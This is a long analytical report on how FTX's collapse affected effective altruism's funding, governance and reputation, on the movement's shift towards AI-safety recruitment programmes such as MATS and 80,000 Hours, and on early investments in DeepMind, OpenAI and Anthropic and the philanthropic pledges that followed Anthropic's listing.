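For grantees still waiting for Future Fund money, the missing money was a more urgent problem than clawbacks. Open Philanthropy invited applications from those who had lost funding, and Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered emergency grants to people who could not cover their immediate costs. Neither could replace a funder that had been committing money at a rate of several hundred million dollars a year. Open Philanthropy was raising its bar for grants at the same time, and the Long-Term Future Fund soon had to turn down or delay projects it would previously have supported.

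Effective Ventures had made its own position worse. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of its American charity in January 2023, writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that some projects had spent money the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. They were in effect spending general funds that nobody had assigned to them. Effective Ventures had also counted on receiving millions more from FTX over the following years. It now requires its projects to keep reserves and has rules for what happens when a project runs out of money.

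Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter. Habryka had set up a new nonprofit for future projects, but the dispute with FTX delayed it. By the time of the lawsuit, the most the nonprofit had done was open a bank account with $50 in it.

In late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 and needed $3 million for the next year. It said in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that most of its earlier funders could no longer support it or expected to give less, mostly for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. A year later it attributed its funding problems to political constraints that large funders faced, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*. By then Good Ventures had withdrawn from several areas, so FTX cannot explain all of Lightcone's later difficulties.

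The loss of a second big funder may have been the largest lasting harm to the field. The Future Fund's staff had mostly come from the same circles as Open Philanthropy's, but they had a separate source of money and made their own decisions. After the fund closed, an AI safety group that Open Philanthropy turned down had few other places to ask for a multimillion-dollar grant.

### What the leaders knew

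In March 2023 Time magazine reported that Bankman-Fried's former colleagues at Alameda had warned several of the movement's leaders, including William MacAskill, about him in 2018 and 2019. The colleagues considered him dishonest and careless about basic financial controls. They could not have described the theft of FTX customers' money, because FTX opened only in 2019.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The investigation and related legal work cost more than $750,000.

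The finding is reassuring on the most serious charge, that leaders knew about the fraud, but it does not address Time's charge that they ignored good reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried. Effective Ventures has not published the details, partly because that could expose people who spoke in confidence and weaken its legal protections.

Robinson opposes a further public inquiry. He argues that the people with the most useful information have legal or personal reasons not to share it, and that an investigator who promised them anonymity could not publish enough to convince sceptics. He also thinks that an investigator from inside the movement would not look independent, and that one from outside might misunderstand it. These are real difficulties, but Robinson also runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has an interest in moving on. An investigator could at least have published a general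 account of which warnings reached people in charge of accepting money, and what those people did about them.

The movement's leaders also said very little in public. In November and December 2022, Effective Ventures required central approval for anything its staff or trustees said publicly about FTX, because its lawyers feared FTX's bankruptcy estate would use these statements in court. It loosened the policy in February 2023. MacAskill tried several times to publish something about FTX, but the lawyers strongly advised against allowing it.

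Robinson is unsure whether the policy was a mistake, since it may have prevented lawsuits. He accepts that it stopped people from working out what had happened and reduced trust in the movement's leaders. The silence did particular harm in a community that prided itself on arguing in public.

### Effective Ventures breaks up

The Charity Commission opened its inquiry into the British charity on 19 December 2022. Two of the charity's trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, also worked on FTX's giving, MacAskill as an unpaid adviser. The Commission found that these dual roles made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for FTX's foundation at any given time. The charity began requiring new trustees to disclose possible conflicts only in October 2022.

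The commission nevertheless found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX money had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. It praised the other trustees for setting the money aside quickly after the collapse. Beckstead and MacAskill had stayed out of decisions about FTX since then, and both resigned during the inquiry. Effective Ventures (2024) stressed that it had started its reforms before the inquiry began, about five weeks after the collapse.

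More fundamentally, the organisation had outgrown its management. Its projects had combined budgets of more than $100 million, but in mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer and no chief executive. Volunteer trustees made the main decisions. It has since hired executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff, and replaced every member of both boards.

Effective Ventures also began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson doubts that these checks would have uncovered the fraud at FTX, since the screening service relies mainly on legal cases and published reports of misconduct. To find it, a charity would probably have needed expert auditors with access to FTX's accounts. Effective Ventures now also gives more weight to judgements of a donor's character, which might have made more difference, since Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had doubts about him.

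In late 2023 the boards decided to turn all the projects, most of which wanted to leave, into independent organisations. While the projects shared a legal entity, a lawsuit over one project's donor threatened all the others, and when one project discussed FTX, even those with no interest in doing so bore the legal risk. Separate organisations avoid these shared risks and have their own boards, but they also have to pay for their own lawyers and accountants, which is most difficult for the smallest ones.

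### Measuring the damage

Fewer than 3% of American adults knew what effective altruism was in April 2022, before FTX collapsed, according to an estimate by Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement. A poll of the general public could therefore easily miss even a large change in opinion among the people who had heard of it. Such a poll would also reveal little about the views of journalists, officials and potential donors, which matter more to a small movement.

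When Rethink Priorities surveyed members of the effective altruism community in December 2022, their satisfaction with the community had fallen by about half a point on a ten-point scale. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders, although most still trusted its organisations. The survey probably missed some of the angriest members, because they had already left.

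The number of people answering the movement's main survey fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2024. The community may have shrunk or become less enthusiastic, but the number of responses also depends on how widely organisers advertise the survey and how many people are tired of filling it in. Conference attendance is no easier to interpret, because organisers cut travel support when money became scarce.

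Web traffic is a guide to interest, though not to approval. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* reports that activity fell at almost everything close to effective altruism after FTX collapsed. Habryka had the impression that LessWrong declined much less than 80,000 Hours or the EA Forum, which are more closely tied to the movement's name. Many of LessWrong's activity figures peaked in 2023, when ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's writing about AI brought in new readers.

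Donation figures are mixed. Giving What We Can's total number of pledgers has kept growing, but a running total can rise while fewer people join each year. The recent rise in money from Coefficient Giving's newer donors suggests that FTX did not permanently frighten off rich people, though those donors may have come because they were worried about AI, whatever they thought of effective altruism.

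Other scandals followed FTX. In early 2023 a trustee of the British charity resigned over sexual misconduct, and that November a dispute on OpenAI's board brought the movement more hostile coverage. Surveys cannot cleanly separate the effects of FTX from those of the later events. The evidence best supports the conclusion that FTX seriously damaged members' trust in their leaders and had a much smaller effect on the general public.

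### The TESCREAL critique

Some critics think Bankman-Fried was a symptom of a flaw in the movement's ideas. The best-known version of this criticism is "The TESCREAL bundle", which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published in the journal First Monday in 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, singularitarians expect AI to transform the world very quickly, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space.

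Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, and that their hopes for improved humans descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They say the same hopes drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task. In their account, people who expect AI to bring utopia and people who fear it will cause extinction both help to justify building it, because both treat it as the most important technology in history. Meanwhile, they argue, AI companies exploit workers, take data and concentrate power.

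Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that developers should build narrower systems with clear uses. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against a defined purpose, but nobody can similarly test a system meant to do everything.

Defenders reply that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true, and that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. A donor who buys bed nets may not want to colonise the galaxy. Many people who fear extinction want to slow AI down, while some enthusiasts want to speed it up.

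The historical account best fits the people who started the field. Bostrom and Sandberg had been Extropians, and the Singularity Institute originally set out to build a powerful AI itself. The account explains much less about GiveWell, or about Stuart Russell, who came to the subject from mainstream computer science. The engineering argument does not depend on this history, and it deserves an answer even from people who reject the charge of eugenics, because AI companies still have no complete way to test a general system before releasing it.

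### Did AI safety suffer too?

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so AI safety lost a major funder just as the public and governments began to take an interest in it. Some projects closed or never started, but by McAleese's estimates the field's full-time staff more than doubled between 2022 and 2025.

It also became easier to work on AI risk without joining effective altruism. Governments opened safety institutes, companies hired more researchers, and some student groups replaced "effective altruism" with "AI safety" in their names. A newcomer in 2024 could take up the subject because of ChatGPT, without reading any arguments about the far future.

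The field is much less separate from effective altruism in its funding than in other respects, because it still depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. Political opponents know this and still describe fellowships and policy groups as part of effective altruism, even when the people in them do not use the name.

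## Student groups and career programmes: from effective altruism to AI safety

Before 2023, most people who came to work on AI risk had encountered effective altruism first, often in a student group. Newcomers now more often start with AI safety itself, according to Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, where the team that makes these grants gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The money pays for courses, student groups, conferences and fellowships, work that effective altruists call community building.

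### From a reading group to a job

The typical route for a recruit is an introductory course, a student group, a conference or retreat, a training programme and then a job. Few people follow every step in order, but Adam Kaufman came close. As a Harvard student he joined a reading group on AI safety, where he made most of his close friends. At a retreat he talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, which placed him at Redwood, and he took time off university to stay there.

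The figures below come from the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* and, for the training programme, from MATS (2026).

| Stage | Who is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Visitors who viewed at least three pages of the Centre's introductory website, 2025 | 40,208 |
| Course | Graduates of the Centre's online courses, 2025 | 769 |
| Student group | Graduates of introductory programmes at groups the Centre supports, 2025 | about 935 |
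| Conference | People who attended EA Global, 2025 | 2,943 |
| Training programme | Offers from MATS, summer 2026 | about 120, from about 2,200 applicants |
| Job | Recent users of the Centre's programmes in jobs it considers high-impact, 2025 | about 2,700 |

The rows count different people, and all but the MATS row cover every cause, so dividing one by another won't show what share of newcomers end up in a job.

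For AI specifically, Coefficient Giving points beginners to BlueDot Impact, which runs an eight-week online course. According to Longterm Wiki, BlueDot has trained more than 7,000 people, and hundreds of them now work in the field.

MATS is for people who are nearly ready to do research. Fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks and receive $15,000, another $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. About three-quarters stay for a funded extension of six to 12 months, according to MATS. In 2026 MATS began running the fellowship three times a year.

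MATS has found it hard to tell which applicants will do well. In three earlier groups, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test that helped people get in did not predict the ratings. These figures cover only people MATS admitted, so they understate how well it can screen out weak candidates. But with about 18 applicants for every offer, MATS has probably turned away many who would have done as well as those it took.

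### What people say led them there

Open Philanthropy ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 to find out which of these efforts had influenced people's careers, partly to judge its own grants. *Introduction & Takeaways* (Rose, 2021) describes the 2020 survey. Open Philanthropy invited people its staff or advisers knew and expected to do especially valuable work, mostly on the long-term future, and 217 took part. They answered questions about their life stories and 34 organisations, writings and types of group. Most of the influences they described probably dated from 2015 to 2018.

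Staff had thought a few efforts might have more than 100 times the effect of the rest, but the credit was spread much more evenly. 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, student and local groups, Bostrom's institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer all did well on several measures. On one measure, conversations with particular people received about 30% of the credit. The student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the total effect of all groups. Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, and on average thought 16 would have been best.

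In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% an effective altruism conference and 11% Yudkowsky's writing. Only 2% named MATS, but the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. In all, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

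Open Philanthropy was asking people about programmes it paid for, which is an obvious reason to question the results. Bergal accepts that this may have made respondents more likely to think of those programmes, and that some respondents came from organisations that do this kind of recruiting. Her team tries to correct for such effects when it uses the results. However, the 60% figure would probably be high even if everyone had answered candidly, because Open Philanthropy was funding so many of the usual routes into the field.

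Both surveys also focused on people already doing the work or likely to do it. Rose notes that the 2020 survey captured very little about people who had started on this path and left, or whom the community had put off entirely. The results are useful for comparing routes into the work, but they can't show how many respondents would have found it anyway.

Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague". Friends in Cambridge's effective altruism group made him think about changing course, and a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try the work before he was certain about it. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he runs, would not exist without MATS. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, thinks he would probably have gone into AI policy without the grant and fellowship he received,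 but more slowly.

Bergal admits to choosing favourable examples. Four of the nine people she profiles at length work for the funder or for programmes that recruit and train others. Two work at Coefficient, one runs MATS and one presents videos for 80,000 Hours.

### AI safety gets its own programmes

Students started several of the new programmes. MATS began in late 2021 as a project of full-time Stanford students. At Harvard, seven to ten people met each week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk before the university had a formal AI safety group. One of them, Gabriel Wu, later directed the Harvard AI Safety Team, which ran a reading group and held retreats with its counterpart at MIT. Stanford students also formed an AI safety group. Many groups used the reading list from the AI Safety Fundamentals course, and BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, took over the course's online version.

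Student groups lose their leaders to graduation every few years, and *Building the field of AI safety* warns that groups without strong organisers easily fall apart. Even Stanford's effective altruism group, one of the four that stood out in the 2020 survey, needed reviving in 2025.

Open Philanthropy had begun to move in the same direction. In *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Zabel (2022) listed field-building focused on AI safety and more material about effective altruism among the areas her team might fund. In March 2023 Alexander Berger brought together people from Open Philanthropy, the Centre and 80,000 Hours, along with William MacAskill, to discuss whether recruiters should talk less about effective altruism and more about particular causes.

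Nearly all of them favoured a shift towards particular causes, according to *Update on cause area focus working group*, but nobody wanted to abandon the term "effective altruism". In an anonymous survey, six of the eight agreed that much of the movement's outreach understated its concern with existential risk, and that this was a problem. Gleiberman made a similar charge that year from outside the movement.

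By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Open Philanthropy's page for the renamed programme gives a total of more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving divided the team's work between a fund for AI and a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

### 80,000 Hours and the Centre go different ways

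80,000 Hours announced on 20 March 2025 that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). AI was already its top priority, but it had continued to cover many other problems. It now considered AGI plausible by 2030 and wanted to help people influence the technology before laws and norms were settled. It did not have enough researchers and writers to cover AI well and keep up its other work.

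80,000 Hours left its older articles online, but it planned to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and to do less to build the effective altruism community. It would still list other jobs on its job board, but with a higher standard for including them. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) describes the change as a bet that might not pay off and says the organisation's values remain the same. Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

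The Centre for Effective Altruism had already chosen instead to promote the movement's general principles. Its board had been open to other directions while it looked for a new chief executive, but Zach Robinson, who got the job, committed the Centre to this one. "EA is not AI safety", he wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* in August 2024. A week after 80,000 Hours' announcement, the Centre's *Stewardship* set out a plan to enlarge the whole movement, and ruled out breaking up or renaming the Centre.

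The Centre's programmes had shrunk moderately in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the number of people using them grew by 20–25% at each level of involvement, while spending on the same activities rose by only 0.4%. Much of the growth came from offering more events. The Centre held nine small "summit" conferences, up from three, and attendance at them rose from 409 to 1,095. The number of people who logged in to the well-established EA Forum rose by only 1%. These figures show that the Centre can attract people to new events, but they are weaker evidence that interest in effective altruism has recovered.

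By early 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism had 66 staff, up from 42 a year before, and was the last project still inside Effective Ventures. Its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) sets a lower target of 10–15% growth for the year so that staff can prepare for faster growth from 2027. 80,000 Hours has continued to work on AI, and its new career advice includes a guide to becoming an AI safety grantmaker. Coefficient funds both organisations, so their disagreement has not forced either to find a new main funder.

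### FTX, ChatGPT or the recruits

Effective altruists have explained the move towards AI safety in several ways: FTX's collapse damaged the movement's reputation, ChatGPT made AI risk easier to take seriously, and many promising recruits cared about AI but not about the wider philosophy. FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so any changes in 2023 followed both events.

MATS began about a year before FTX collapsed and ChatGPT was released, and Zabel's team was considering grants for AI safety groups in March 2022, so neither event can have started the move to AI safety. The group that Berger convened in 2023 said it met because of the FTX collapse, rapid progress in AI and wider acceptance of AI risk. Its members rated the damage from FTX at an average of 4.5 out of 10. Its report says that Open Philanthropy's own shift was already under way.

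Open Philanthropy said it chose the team's new name because of the people it wanted to recruit. In its *AMA* (2023), it explained that people do not need to be longtermists to work on risks from AI or biology, and that the name did not reflect a sharp change in what the team did. It did not mention FTX there, but this proves little, because an organisation has little to gain by announcing that its old name has become an embarrassment. 80,000 Hours based its 2025 decision on the pace of AI progress, and by then FTX had been bankrupt for more than two years.

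Progress in AI best explains why student groups and career programmes shifted from effective altruism towards AI safety, and it helps explain why they drew a new kind of recruit. The collapse of FTX probably made organisations quicker to drop the name "effective altruism". The evidence about what recruits wanted is weaker, because most of it comes from the people recruiting them.

### More researchers, fewer questions

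Bergal defended the spending by arguing that someone who persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety almost doubles their own contribution. This is true only if the friend would not have entered the field anyway and the recruiter did not give up more valuable work. Some readers doubted that recruits would have time to become useful before AI systems overtook them as researchers. Bergal replied that many people, including some students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

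By 2026 MATS had supported more than 500 researchers. According to MATS, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded organisations or research teams. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, the most frequently mentioned benefits were better research skills and a stronger CV, followed by professional connections. MATS warns that successful and enthusiastic alumni were more likely to answer.

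People interested in other problems have lost a good deal of career support. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this and pointed them to smaller services such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer wrote that the pivot might be justified but objected that the community had little say in it. Another critic, replying to Bergal, reported meeting dozens of people who felt pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or experience. Supporters answered that the field also needs managers, recruiters and policy experts, and that many capable people underrate themselves.

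Students may also lose the habit of asking whether a piece of work does any good. Effective altruism groups taught them to compare problems before choosing one, and those who go straight into AI safety may never do so. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours sees some worrying signs that people in AI safety are losing sight of the wider aim, though she has also met some who question the field's accepted views. 80,000 Hours considers this habit especially important at AI companies, where a well-meaning employee can do a lot of accidental harm.

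Many recruits go to AI companies. Wu joined OpenAI to work on alignment, and Nanda worked at Anthropic before Google DeepMind. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS reported that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. The boundary between safety and capabilities jobs is not always clear. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, one former fellow who chose "capabilities" described the job as "Alignment and pretraining", and pretraining is the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities.

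Another commenter argued that even a much worse ratio would be acceptable. If 10,000 people worked on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and MATS sent 500 more to each side, the number of capabilities researchers for every safety researcher would fall from ten to seven. This is reassuring only if the ratio is what matters. If the danger depends on how soon powerful systems arrive, 500 more people building them could still leave less time to prepare.

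A harsher critic blamed the same kind of recruitment for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and suspected that it had done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames recruitment for those companies must also credit it with the whole movement to prevent an AI catastrophe. Without that movement, she argued, the world would have gained little time and would understand the danger less. She added that AI now attracts so much money and talent from elsewhere that new recruits can hardly speed it up as the companies' founders may have done. That is a good defence of most of today's programmes, but it does not settle whether the earlier recruitment did more good than harm.

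Habryka would judge each programme by where it sends people. He expects good results from programmes that put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and bad results from those that mostly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. By that standard, a fellowship could have a bad record even if all its alumni had "safety" in their job titles.

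## Investing in AI companies, and giving from the fortunes they made

Some of the people who feared AI most bought shares in the companies building it. They hoped to influence those companies from the inside, and several made large profits. If the founders and staff of these companies give as much as they have promised, they could pay for far more safety work than all earlier donors combined.

### A stake in DeepMind

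Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind soon after it opened in London in 2010 and joined its board. He has said in interviews that he wanted someone worried about safety to have a voice in the company. A shareholder can ask questions that an outside critic cannot, but also earns more if the company grows quickly.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $400 million or more, according to press reports. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but the early shareholders no longer had a say, so Tallinn's influence as an owner ended after only a few years. When the news site Semafor interviewed him in 2023, he thought his strategy of investing in AI companies to make them safer had failed.

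### Thirty million dollars for a partnership

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because Elon Musk and Sam Altman did not want Google to control the most advanced AI. OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed something bigger. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work.

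Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It thought safety researchers would need to work inside the leading AI companies. It also thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on risk if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment and future policy problems. OpenAI also had other donors, so it would not depend on Open Philanthropy as much as many safety groups did.

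Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two most important labs. It also consulted other AI labs and safety groups, but readers could not tell how much weight it gave their opinions.

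The announcement acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work aimed to advance the state of the art. It did not discuss whether giving such an organisation $30 million might bring dangerous AI closer, a concern that has since become the main complaint about the grant.

### Anthropic's first investors

After the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, Tallinn led the new company's first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Anthropic promised to study safety on the most capable models, which it would have to build itself. Tallinn later said he was glad to see a company focused on safety, but worried that he was also helping the technology spread.

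Anthropic's second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million, $500 million of it from FTX. FTX supplied about 70% of the money Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. FTX's shares carried no votes, so it had less formal power at Anthropic than Open Philanthropy had obtained at OpenAI for $30 million.

FTX had held almost 8% of Anthropic. When FTX went bankrupt, its estate took over the shares and sold them in two stages in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying customers and other creditors. That was more than twice what FTX had paid, but the estate missed most of the later gains. At the valuation of the November 2026 listing, 1% of the company was worth about $15 billion.

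Moskovitz and Cari Tuna kept their stake for longer. A spokesperson quoted by Pollard said they transferred it in 2025 to a nonprofit, which they have not named, to avoid profiting personally. They no longer stand to gain privately, but whoever directs that nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

### The charge of acceleration

Some of the sharpest critics of these deals are themselves worried about AI risk. They argue that people who wanted to make AI safe helped to start the race they now warn about:

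1. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, their first investor.
2. Google's purchase of DeepMind, along with the warnings in *Superintelligence*, encouraged Musk and Altman to start a competitor.
3. Open Philanthropy gave that competitor money and, by joining its board, made it a respectable employer for people worried about AI.
4. Some of those people made important advances. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and Tom Brown led the engineering of the language model GPT-3. Christiano helped develop training on human feedback, which OpenAI later used to make ChatGPT helpful.
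5. Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown then co-founded Anthropic with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX. A third strong lab put more pressure on the others to release products quickly, leaving less time to make the technology safe.

Defenders reply that the companies would have found money anyway. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI might have asked its founding donors for more, or turned to investors before 2019, when Microsoft promised it $1 billion. Google could easily afford DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had led some of the most successful research in the field.

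That answer is convincing for the years after 2019, but weaker for those before. OpenAI says it received about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy supplied almost a quarter of the total. OpenAI would very probably have survived without the grant, though it might have run fewer experiments or looked for investors earlier. For Anthropic, the uncertain period is 2022, when technology shares were falling and ChatGPT had not yet appeared. Other investors might have replaced FTX's $500 million, but probably on terms less favorable to the company.

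Employees with effective altruist motives may have mattered more than the money. One defender of the OpenAI grant, who thinks it was probably Open Philanthropy's best, guesses that they brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He still believes their influence over OpenAI was worth it. Few of them owed their jobs to the grant, so even if his guess is right, Open Philanthropy is responsible for only part of the speed-up.

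Another reply is that if some company is going to lead, it should be a careful one. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company that builds the technology responsibly raises the standard for its competitors, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). A leading lab can also study dangers that appear only in the most capable models, and governments are more likely to listen to it.

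Both sides can accept that faster AI progress is harmful and still disagree about whether an AI company does good overall. Nobody has reliable numbers, but suppose each month of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A company that brings advanced AI forward by six months then adds 0.6 points of risk, and its research and example must remove more than that to make up for it. If it brings AI forward by three years, they must remove more than 3.6 points. In 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was bad in itself but thought it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world.

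Some evidence could narrow the disagreement. Records of the offers that OpenAI and Anthropic turned down would show how easily they could have replaced their early backers. Internal schedules would show whether Google and OpenAI released models sooner because of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy planned to review in depth, after three years, whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and a detailed public answer would be more useful than any outsider's guess.

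The public record partly supports each side. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying its safety precautions to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about eight months, as Amodei's theory predicts. But some early supporters had understood that Anthropic would not push the limits of the technology, and by 2024 its models were among the best on sale.

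The evidence for the race to the top would be stronger if competitors had copied an expensive precaution, such as delaying a profitable product. Published policies cost much less, and companies can rewrite them.

### What a board could do

The OpenAI grant was a bet that a board seat would give safety-minded people influence when it mattered. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, became a director later that year. She did not represent Open Philanthropy, but she came from the same circle. So did Tasha McCauley, another director, who was also a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain.

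On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. The four were Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo. They said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company, so no investor could legally stop them.

Over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

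The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it gave them little control when the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. A board seat gives influence only while the staff and those who pay for the computers accept the board's decisions.

The episode is a poor test of whether safety-minded directors can stop a dangerous project, because no such project seems to have been at issue. The law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The directors also barely explained themselves to employees, and might have kept more support if they had given detailed reasons. The dispute is even less informative about Karnofsky's four years on the board, when any influence he had would have been quieter. His defenders say he made time for questions of safety and governance, which is plausible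 but almost impossible to measure.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other questions put to shareholders, and employees have a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's staff have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

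### Where the new money would come from

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. Its founders held about 1.69 billion of them before the sale, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Their promise to give away 80% therefore covers about 1.35 billion shares:

1.69 billion × 0.8 × $83 = $112 billion

That is about 14 times the $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014, but the founders have not handed over the shares. Three other sources of giving are separate from their pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) reports estimates by the news site TechCrunch for employees and matching, and the figures here adjust those estimates to the offering price.

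| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who decides | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder | Some shares from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | about $20 billion | Each employee | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for employees | about $46 billion | Mainly the employees it matches | Mostly from spring 2027 |

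The dates depend on lockups, which are agreements not to sell shares for a set time after a listing. The lockups last up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, though some shares could become available for sale earlier, depending on when the company reports its quarterly results.

The Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic's shares. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity, so it can choose freely between grants to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Anthropic says the fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. It lists help for workers who lose out to AI as one possible use of the money, and so far it has not promised the money to AI safety.

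The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and has the power to appoint the company's board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Its funding does not depend on anyone keeping a pledge, but it can give away anything like that sum only if OpenAI prospers. It would also be an awkward funder for groups that want OpenAI to slow down.

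### One employee's gift

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation-matching scheme. Anthropic gives three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge. It matches newer employees' pledges one for one, up to a quarter of their shares. The matching shares have no voting rights. Only gifts to charities qualify, so employees cannot use the match for political donations.

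Take an imaginary early employee, Maya, who gives 20,000 shares to a donor-advised fund in the summer of 2027. At the offering price, the sums would be:

| | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's gift | 20,000 | $1.66 million |
| Anthropic's match | 60,000 | $4.98 million |
| Total in the fund | 80,000 | $6.64 million |

A newer colleague who gave the same number of shares would have 40,000 in the fund, worth $3.32 million. If Maya sold her shares first and gave the cash, she would normally owe tax on the profit, so giving the shares directly leaves more for charity.

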